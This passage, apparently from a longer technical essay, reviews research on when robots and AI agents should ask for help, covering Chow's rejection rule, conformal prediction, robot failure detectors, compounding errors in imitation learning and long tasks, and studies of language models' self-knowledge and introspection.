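Once the robot has some estimate of its chance of being right, it needs a rule for when to ask. Let *p* be that chance, *E* the cost of an error and *A* the cost of asking. Acting costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average. If the person always answers correctly, asking costs just *A*, so the robot should ask when

*A* < (1 − *p*) × *E*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *A*/*E*.

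This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow set out in a 1970 paper on pattern recognition. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for asking, the robot should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 0.9. If the operator is wrong 5% of the time, the expected penalty for asking rises to 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the threshold falls to 0.85.

The rule requires less self-knowledge than it might seem to, because a system needs to know only whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with a threshold of 0.8 will act the same way whether its true chance is 0.88 or 0.96.

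But the threshold can depend on the situation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of asking varies with the input. If the delivery robot stops to ask in the middle of a road, asking might cost 9, and the threshold drops to 0.1. A robot that is only 50% sure should then keep going, although it would have been right to stop and ask on the pavement. To apply the rule well, the robot needs to know where it is and how quickly someone can answer.

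The more serious problem is an inaccurate *p*. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed that the true probabilities are known, and later work found that his rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Suppose the delivery robot moves to a new district, where it reports a confidence of 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time. It calculates an expected cost of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for acting, which is less than the cost of 1 for asking, so it doesn't ask. The actual average cost of acting is 0.3 × 10 = 3.

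| Confidence 0.95 | True chance of being right | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 95% | 0.5 | 1 | Act |
| After the shift | 70% | 3 | 1 | Ask |

The robot makes the same choice in both rows because its confidence hasn't changed, and a person standing by makes no difference if the robot never asks for help.

### Setting the threshold from past results

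Conformal prediction is a way to set a threshold without trusting the system's confidence. Instead of a single answer, it produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a robot choosing among plans, it works like this:

1. Collect a number of past tasks for which someone has recorded the right plan.
2. For each task, calculate 1 minus the confidence the robot gave to the right plan. A high value means that the robot found the right plan implausible.
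3. Sort these values. With *N* tasks and a target of 1 − ε, find the value in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it *q*.
4. For each new task, keep every plan with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*.

Suppose there are 19 past tasks and the target is 85%. The cutoff is the 17th smallest value, because 20 × 0.85 = 17. If that value is 0.72, the robot keeps every plan with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28, or 28%. Given plans with confidences of 55%, 30%, 10% and 5%, it keeps the first two.

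The proof works by ranking the new task's value together with the values of the 19 old tasks. If nothing distinguishes the new task from the old ones, its value is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it has a 17/20 = 85% chance of being among the lowest 17. In that case the robot has kept the right plan. The proof holds even if the robot's confidence is inaccurate.

The guarantee assumes that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new tasks is equally probable. This holds for independent tasks from an unchanging source, but a shift between the old and new tasks generally violates it. If the robot moves to a building where the right plan's value exceeds 0.72 in 40% of tasks, its sets will contain the right plan only 60% of the time. The guarantee therefore fails in much the same circumstances as Chow's rule.

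In 2021 Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed an adaptive version for data that drift. It adjusts the permitted error rate *a* after every task:

new *a* = old *a* + γ × (target error rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 15% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers *a* by 0.017, which makes later sets larger. A success raises it by 0.003. These changes balance only when 15% of the sets miss, so the long-run error rate approaches the target even if the data shift in an arbitrary way.

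This method supports the doubters' case because it is a simple feedback loop whose only memory is one number. By the definition used here, though, it is also a performance monitor, since that number depends on the system's record of its own errors. Like the metacognitive loop, it helps only with mistakes the system can survive, such as a wrong turn but not a fall into an open drain. The system also has to find out the right answer after every task, including those where it didn't ask for help.

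### A robot that asks, with and without reflection

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help. In its system, KnowNo, a language model reads a description of the scene and an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave", then proposes four plans. The researchers add a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model picks one of the five by letter. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option. If conformal prediction leaves one plan, the robot carries it out. If several remain, say one with a metal bowl and one with a plastic bowl, the robot asks a person to choose.

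Planning several steps ahead breaks the exchangeability assumption, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues solved this by treating each sequence of steps as a single case and using the lowest confidence in the sequence as its score.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which it knew only in part. KnowNo succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%, while the same planner without help succeeded in 38%. But KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which added up the planner's confidence in the most likely plans until it reached a set total, needed help at 72% of steps to do about as well.

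A second test, with a mobile robot in an office kitchen, had a target of 85%. The robot's plans were right 87% of the time, but it completed only 76% of the tasks. This is because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the gripper holds on to the bottle. Ren and colleagues also assume that the description of the scene is complete and that the person answers faithfully.

GPT-3.5 had an unhelpful preference for options D and E. With it as the language model, the plans still met the target, but the robot needed help in 86% of tasks, up from 67%. As long as conditions stay the same, then, a system with poor knowledge of its own accuracy can be as reliable as one with good knowledge, but it has to ask for help more often, so better self-knowledge would mainly save the person's time.

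In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) tested whether reflection provides that saving. They first gave a language model 400 tasks with the valid plans marked by people, and had it explain why those plans were valid. For each new task, their system finds the three most similar earlier tasks and shows the model their explanations. The model then reasons about its options before choosing. The researchers ran the system with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 household tasks, many involving safety, both with and without conformal prediction. Figures in the table are percentages, and the target for conformal prediction was 85%.

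| Method | Right plan among those kept | Asked for help | Asked when the task was clear | Wrong when it was sure | Kept exactly the valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Introspective planning with conformal prediction | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Plain prompt | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 |
| Plain prompt with reasoning | 87.5 | 67.0 | 10.3 | 30.8 | 79.0 |
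| Reasoning with the model's own past examples | 88.0 | 65.0 | 2.6 | 26.1 | 81.5 |
| Introspective planning alone | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

The top two rows directly compare the same scheme with and without reflection. Reflection nearly eliminated needless questions and reduced overconfident mistakes. The first row also shows a weakness of conformal guarantees. KnowNo came within half a point of its target, but it was wrong about a third of the time when it didn't ask for help. The target is an average over all tasks, including those where a person made the final choice.

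Reflection isn't the only difference between the two systems, because introspective planning also has 400 worked examples based on people's answers. The lower rows help to separate these effects. Asking the model to reason raised the share of exactly right sets from 73.5% to 79%, and showing it reasoning it had produced earlier raised the share to 81.5%. Basing the examples on human answers brought the largest increase, to 93%. Liang and colleagues explain that without those answers the model often wrote misleading examples for itself.

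The reflection is also mostly about the task. For example, explaining why Coke and Sprite both count as soda describes drinks, not the robot's abilities. The comparison is therefore better evidence for reasoning before acting, together with good examples, than for a self-model. It doesn't test robustness to shift, because the test tasks were the same kind as the calibration tasks.

### Alarms for robots at work

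A robot can choose the right plan and still fail to carry it out, for example by dropping a bowl. Many recent robots use a learned policy that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025), a study of failure detectors, reports that such general-purpose policies succeed at 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones. Researchers have therefore built detectors that monitor the robot while it works.

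Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors only on successful runs, since nobody can list every way to fail. Their best detector estimates how unusual the robot's recent observations are and raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds a threshold that varies over the course of the task. They set this threshold with conformal prediction, which limits how often successful runs trigger false alarms if conditions stay the same.

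The best scores had a balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so an alarm that always sounds gets 50%. A detector could reach 76% by catching 90% of failures with false alarms in 38% of successful runs, or by catching 62% with false alarms in 10%, so you can't tell from the figure alone whether the alarm is useful for a given job.

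The results after a shift were worse on real robots. In one task, Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel that the robot had to fold and put a blue spatula beside it. In another, they gave the robot a green towel to clean up a spill after it had trained with white and grey ones. With thresholds from the original conditions, most detectors flagged most runs as failures, including successful ones, and in some cases they flagged almost every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow and jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a robot that has just entered a new setting has no such runs.

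In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) try to avoid false alarms by requiring two signs of trouble at once, a run of unfamiliar observations and uncertainty about what to do. They measure uncertainty by sampling many possible movements and calculating their entropy. They don't use variance because it would also be high when the robot can pass an obstacle on either side. Across five simulated and real environments, their method predicted failures more accurately and faster than earlier ones.

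Requiring both signs works well for the yellow paving, where the input is unfamiliar but the robot knows what to do. It doesn't help with the polished stone if the robot is confidently wrong. It can only reduce the number of alarms, so Römer and colleagues give up some detections in exchange for fewer interruptions.

The detector in *SAFE* is a small network that reads the policy's internal activity and learns from labelled successes and failures on several tasks. The table gives averages over simulated tasks that the detectors had not seen. Each figure is the chance that a detector scores a random failed run higher than a random successful one.

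| Source of the failure score | Average on new tasks |
|---|---|
| The policy's own probabilities for its actions | 54–62% |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 62–71% |
| Distance between internal features and stored examples | 58–74% |
| Small network trained on internal features | 77–78% |

The researchers could calculate the top row for only two of the four combinations of policy and benchmark, so it isn't strictly comparable. Still, the policy's internal activity contained information about failure that its confidence largely didn't reflect. That supports using internal states, and reading them took less than a thousandth of a second. But the small network was trained on labelled failures, which a simple count of disagreements doesn't use. The comparison also didn't include an equally good detector trained only on the camera images, so it doesn't show that the policy has privileged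 access to its own failures. The small network is a separate detector that engineers added, and the policy doesn't use its warning.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on distribution shift and the timing of alarms. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates detectors on deliberately altered cases to see whether this makes them more reliable when conditions change. *FailureSpot* (2026) scores every moment of a run and compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

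A request for help can come too late to prevent a failure. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, one earlier method usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished. In some examples in *SAFE*, the alarm came only after an object had slipped from the gripper. A person can pick up a dropped towel and let the robot try again, but preventing a fall on a ramp requires an alarm while the robot can still stop safely and a fallback that works before anyone answers.

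## Does self-checking stop errors from compounding?

A late alarm does the most harm in a long task, because later steps build on the mistake before anyone catches it. But length is a problem in itself. Suppose a machine gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any single error ruins the task. It then completes 100 steps with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

For 1,000 steps the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

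This calculation treats every step as equally hard. When errors compound, later steps get harder, so the odds are even worse. A designer can train the machine to recover from its mistakes, or catch each mistake before the next step. Only the second approach needs a check, which something other than the machine can do.

### Why copying an expert can go wrong

In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from an expert's examples. Suppose the delivery robot learns to drive from recordings of a careful human driver. The driver never strays onto the grass verge, so the recordings don't show how to get off it. If a small steering error takes the robot onto the grass, it has no example to follow.

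In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a limit on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the chance that the learner chooses differently from the expert in the situations the expert meets. The learner's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

*T*²ε.

The length counts twice because a longer run has more steps where a mistake can happen and more steps that each mistake can spoil. If the robot has a 0.1% chance per step of getting stuck on the verge for good, it spends on average about 4.9 of the first 100 steps there, and about 18.8 of the first 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps spent on the verge. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2.

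*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous output. When it uses its own previous output instead, it can be expected to make about 29 mistakes in 100 steps. The same would happen to a robot that tracks which side of the street it is on by updating its last record at each crossing. After one slip, every record is wrong until a second slip happens to correct it.

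### Training on one's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner tries the task and gets into situations of its own making.
3. The expert marks what it would have done in each of them.
4. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the process repeats from step 2.

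With enough rounds, the extra loss is at most about *u* × *T* × ε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself gets into, and *u* is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert could always get the robot off the verge in three steps, *u* would be about 3, and the extra loss would grow in proportion to *T*. If the robot can fall into a canal, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) confirms that, in the worst case, no algorithm can beat squared growth, even if it can question the expert.

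DAgger did well in two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer from a human player. When it only copied the player's laps, more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the controller never fell off the track after 15 rounds of training with one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only by copying often got stuck against obstacles, because its expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get free. DAgger's controller also got stuck at first, but the expert's corrections taught it what to do there. DAgger helped less with reading handwritten words, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous letter was the only part of the input that came from the program's own output, so errors had less chance to compound.

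Like Kumar and colleagues' walking robot, these controllers learned to recover from their own mistakes without reflection. But this works only if the expert knows what to do in the situations the learner creates during training, and if those situations resemble the ones the learner will create in use. A worn wheel, for example, could cause mistakes that never came up in training.

### When plain copying is enough

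The squared bound assumes a given error rate per step. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead analyse how many demonstrations a learner needs, and their result is more favourable to plain copying. They train the learner with log loss, where the penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the learner assigned to the expert's action. The sum of these penalties over a run measures how low a probability the learner assigned to the expert's whole sequence of actions.

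The simplest case is an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. Suppose the learner must choose among 1,000 possible driving rules, one of which is the expert's, and each rule applies at every step. A rule that would depart from the expert in more than 1% of runs is unlikely to match all of 1,000 demonstrations. One can therefore be about 95% sure that every rule that does match them all departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs, whether a run has 10 steps or 10,000. If each departure can spoil a whole run, the expected damage grows in proportion to the run's length, not its square.

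Squared growth can return if the learner needs a separate rule for each step, or if the expert acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues also assume that the learner can represent the expert's rule. This may explain why their result doesn't conflict with the racing game, where a linear controller working from a tiny image probably couldn't copy a human exactly. Under their assumptions, questioning the expert gives no general advantage. They accept that questioning probably helps in practice, for reasons the theory doesn't yet explain.

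In tests with a simulated walker and an Atari game, performance relative to the expert didn't get worse as the task got longer. The tests normalised total reward so that it didn't grow with task length.

### When quick reactions amplify an error

A machine can copy a choice between left and right exactly, but it will always copy a steering angle with some small error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an error grows by 5% a step, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

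The result holds even in some systems where disturbances die away on their own and the expert acts smoothly. In the proof, the learner faces two possible systems, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell which one it is in. Each expert's reactions would destabilise the other's system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but then the learner wouldn't be copying the expert. Any smooth, deterministic rule that copies the demonstrations well must therefore amplify errors in at least one of the systems.

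Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Plain copying did badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by a more complex random process, did better, and it improved again when it chose four or eight actions at a time and carried them out without new observations. Eventually, every learned controller did worse than doing nothing. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies these action chunks and more exploratory training data as remedies. But if the system is unstable to begin with, expert demonstrations alone can't guarantee good control unless they are varied enough.

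This complicates the view that fast feedback makes a machine robust, because here the learned reactions added to the error and reacting less often reduced it. But the remedies aren't evidence for self-awareness either, since executing an action chunk involves even less monitoring than ordinary control.

### A checker on a hundred steps

In the earlier example of 100 steps with a 1% error rate, a checker that catches and repairs 80% of errors before the next step would cut the error rate to 0.2%. The chance of success would rise to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

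Alternatively, the machine could make three independent attempts at each step and take the majority answer. The vote fails only if at least two attempts are wrong, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

The chance of completing all 100 steps is then 97%. But if half the errors have a cause that affects all three attempts at once, there is a 0.5% chance at each step that all three are wrong together. The vote can't correct those errors, so the chance of completing all 100 steps falls to about 60%.

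| Arrangement | Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Checker repairs 80% of errors | 0.2% | 82% | 14% |
| Checker misses half the errors completely and repairs 80% of the rest | 0.6% | 55% | 0.2% |
| Vote of three, independent errors | 0.03% | 97% | 74% |
| Vote of three, half the errors in common | 0.51% | 60% | 0.6% |

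The checker must also leave correct steps alone. If it spoils more than about 0.8% of them by trying to fix them, the machine would do better without it.

Nothing in the table depends on who does the checking. An error survives with probability

chance of an error × chance that the check misses it, given that it happened.

A self-check has an advantage if the machine has privileged access to its own processing, but a disadvantage if whatever caused the mistake also makes the check miss it. Suppose the delivery robot misreads a smudged house number, 17, as 11. Reading it again with the same vision network will probably give 11 again. A list of the street's addresses would catch the mistake if there is no number 11, even though the list contains no information about the robot. In the calculation, a check is more useful when it fails independently of the thing it checks, and a self-check can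 easily be less independent than a cruder check from outside.

### Language models that repeat their mistakes

Language models can also compound their errors, because their earlier output becomes part of their input. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the facts, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

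Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but when they answered without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. If accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, the chance of an error-free run would have stayed above 50% until about turn 69, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

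To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then scored its answer at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if the model added the correct number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error didn't automatically spoil the next answer. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history of that length, but planted errors still made them worse. This is likely because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so they are more likely to produce a wrong sum after a series of wrong sums.

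Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason did equally well at turn 100 whatever share of the history was wrong, even when all of it was. They seem to have avoided repeating their mistakes without reflecting on them, because their written reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Training for success on whole tasks may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Their earlier reasoning was also removed from the history, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh.

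When Sinha and colleagues asked models to recheck their previous total at every turn, Gemma3 models improved at first, then did worse later because the checks filled their context window. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Deleting older turns from the history worked better. This is safe when a task needs only the latest total, but not when an agent needs to remember what a customer asked for an hour ago.

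Majority voting helped only slightly in these tests. All the votes came from one model given the same history, so they probably shared many errors. Voting also can't correct a model that is usually wrong. When Sinha and colleagues asked for two additions per turn, the models without reasoning failed almost at once.

Adding up numbers is a narrow task, and a newer model might behave differently. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, while none of the models that answered directly managed more than six. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of agents that failed at more realistic tasks. They judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in the household text game ALFWorld. These figures are rough because it is often debatable which step was the mistake.

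### Do agents recover during long tasks?

The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a person. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a very simple model explained METR's early results fairly well. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, so its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, for example from 50% to 25%.

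The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 59-minute tasks half the time. If its failure rate were constant, it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. At a constant failure rate, tasks would have to be about 70 times shorter for a 99% success rate than for a 50% one. Ord took the fit as a sign that tasks have many parts that must all go right, and that agents were not good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

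Human performance declined more slowly. People completed about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still completed more than 20%. People may be better at going back and fixing mistakes, which would support the case for reflection. But as Ord notes, averaging over people of different ability would produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected anything.

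Later analyses, including one by Ord himself in 2026, concluded that agents' failure rates also fall as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curves in these analyses can't show that the risk falls within a task. Suppose half the tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 5%. The average risk starts at about 2.6% per minute. After an hour, most attempts at the harder tasks have failed. The average risk among surviving attempts has fallen by almost 90%, to about 0.3%, although the risk within each task never changed.

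Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information. If the risk per minute is constant, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task of the same kind. If the risk rises during a task, the two one-hour successes are more likely, because the second attempt starts again at the lower risk. Zhao therefore compares the curve for succeeding twice with the curve for succeeding once.

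METR's data show no clear evidence that any agent's risk of failure falls during a task. In the first version of the data, the results for five leading models suggested that the risk rises for at least part of the task. In the second version, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long humans take. The method also assumes that long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard cases as short ones. If human time is only loosely related to difficulty for an agent, that could also look like a rising risk. Zhao concludes that researchers need to test agents on the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues did this with a very simple task, keeping a running total, and the error rate rose in models that didn't reason first.

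### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took redundancy much further than a vote of three. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models nearly always failed with more than five or six disks.

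The system, MAKER, makes a separate language model call for each move. The call receives the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. It doesn't receive the rest of the history, so old errors can't make new ones more likely. MAKER repeats the call until one answer has *k* more votes than any other, then goes on to the next move.

If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the right one wins with probability

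1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all the moves, and a lead of four gives 99%. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain practical. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and the system made every move correctly.

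The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. When the model was run twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never made a mistake on the same step both times. In the full task, though, a few steps were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for short ones. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is too long or in the wrong format. When the program tried to repair such answers instead, the first two votes at a step were both wrong more often than expected by chance.

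Discarding long answers is a kind of monitoring, because it relies on a sign that the model's processing has gone wrong. But the rule only checks length and format, and the model never assesses its own work. The result shows that a system can stop errors from accumulating over a million steps with almost no self-awareness. The experiment didn't test robustness to distribution shift, because the rules and the type of step stayed the same throughout.

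### What redundancy needs

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle suits voting unusually well. A short description of the position contains everything needed to choose the next move, and the strategy allows only one correct move from each position, so a program can count exact matches. A proposed move also has no effect until the vote is over. The delivery robot could compare three planned routes this way, but it can't make three independent attempts at a kerb if the first one breaks its wheel.

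The steps must be small as well. With a 1% error rate per move, giving each call 100 moves instead of one would multiply the total cost by about 2.7, and giving it 1,000 would multiply the cost by about 23,000, because entirely correct answers become rarer. Many tasks are hard to divide into such small steps. Answers can also be hard to compare, since two good paragraphs of a report won't match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would also need to be reliable.

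The case for reflection is stronger when the plan may be wrong. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and if it had been a bad one, the votes would have agreed on a million useless moves. An agent may need only a simple expectation to notice that its work isn't approaching the goal, but finding the cause is harder. If a program fails to run at step 80 because of a wrong assumption at step 12, the agent has to go back through its own work and revise what depends on that assumption. This is reflection in the sense used here, although another agent with the same records might do it equally well.

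Someone also has to decide how large a lead in votes is enough. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three after measuring the model's error rate on a sample of steps. If conditions changed and that rate rose to 10%, completing the same task with 95% reliability would require a lead of eight. A system could detect the change itself, because the share of pairs of votes that disagree would rise from about 0.2% to about 18%, and it could then require a larger lead. That would be a simple form of metacognition, though it would miss a change that made all the votes wrong in the same way.

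## Do language models know themselves well enough for reflection to help?

Counting split votes shows how reliable a language model is, but it requires running the model several times at every step. A model that had accurate information about its own mistakes, and acted on it, could skip most of those runs and go back only to the steps that were probably wrong. Nelson and Narens called these two abilities monitoring and control, and a language model could fail at either.

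### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model has privileged access to itself. They asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter of the reply if someone asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The model had to predict at once, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked for the country in a separate conversation. If the model said Togo, the right prediction was "o".

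Untrained models did about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on types of prompt that neither had trained on.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
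|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being stronger. More data didn't remove the advantage either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

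In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it further to predict itself. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35% of the time and the old behaviour 22% of the time. This matters for robustness because a stored record of the old behaviour would have been out of date. They suggest that the model simulates itself, and it may do so by working out internally what it would answer, then identifying the second letter of that answer.

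Self-simulation would also explain the ability's limits. The models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story, perhaps because a model can't simulate a whole story in the time it takes to produce one word. On some questions they beat the simple rule but had no advantage over an outsider. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama. The training also didn't consistently improve performance on self-knowledge tasks that were less like it. The ability therefore held up with new prompts and changed behaviour, but not under larger shifts.

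Giving a model the prompt is a simpler way to find out what it would say than asking it to predict its answer, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. An outsider with a copy of the model can do this too, and it takes about as much compute as asking for a prediction.

An agent usually needs to know whether its answer is right, which depends on the world as well as on the agent. The evidence for privileged access is weaker here. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested how well five language models could predict, without extra training, whether answers from each of five models were correct. Models had no consistent advantage when the answers were their own.

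### Self-knowledge shown in choices

A model's statements about its own confidence are hard to interpret because it has learned from vast amounts of text in which people express doubt. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore studied models' choices, as psychologists do with animals. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on a set of questions. It then answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. Ackerman had already tested the model on the new questions, so its choices show whether it keeps the ones it can answer.

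A model could also do well by passing on questions that look hard to anyone. Ackerman controlled for topic, question length, human difficulty ratings and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many of the 17 models still chose better than chance, and newer ones generally did better. But the highest remaining correlation between a model's choices and its earlier accuracy was only about 0.3.

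Suppose a model and its teammate would each get half of 100 questions right, and the model keeps 50 and passes the rest to the teammate. If the correlation between keeping a question and getting it right is 0.3, the model gets 32.5 of its 50 right on average, compared with 25 if it chose at random. The teammate adds 25, so the team scores 57.5. With perfect self-knowledge, the team would score 75.

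Models fall short partly because their internal signal of doubt is often unreliable and partly because they follow it imperfectly. Ackerman also compared the models' choices with the entropy of the probabilities they had given to the possible answers in the earlier test, as a rough stand-in for this signal. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. The probabilities were often poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a model that followed them perfectly would still have made many bad choices.

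The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong but not which answer it gave, and has to choose a different one. Rewording a prompt can itself change a model's answer, so Ackerman compared the results with a version that said the earlier answer had been lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told the earlier answer was wrong than when told it was lost.

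However, they might have done this by adding random noise to their choices. In a conference poster on the same work, Ackerman (2026) reports that only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed every check against such explanations on both sets of questions. One check was based on which answer a model switched to. In the interim report *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4o switched to its previous second choice 73% of the time on factual questions, compared with the 33% expected from switching at random among the other three options.

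Ackerman chose unusual rules to take the models beyond familiar situations, but the questions came from standard benchmarks and were still of the same kind. The games also don't show whether a model chooses better than a simple program that asks it each question several times and passes when the answers differ.

### Noticing an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, first published in 2025, in which Jack Lindsey tested whether a model would notice changes he made to its internal state. He told the model that someone might inject a "thought" into its processing. In some trials he then added a pattern of internal activity that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asked whether the model detected anything.

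Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly. It did so before the injection had affected its output enough for it to infer the concept from its own words. Lindsey warns that the rest of such a report may be made up. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar effect in an open-weight model and reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of injections.

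The dispute is about what the models detect. An injection might only make a model more likely to answer yes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) controlled for this in several ways. The results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, but some evidence of detection remained. As its title indicates, a model may notice an injection regardless of which concept was injected. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes another possibility researchers have examined, that the injection makes the earlier text of the conversation look unusual to the model, which then infers that something is wrong. *Latent Introspection* also cites a 2026 study in which models that detected injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to their input.

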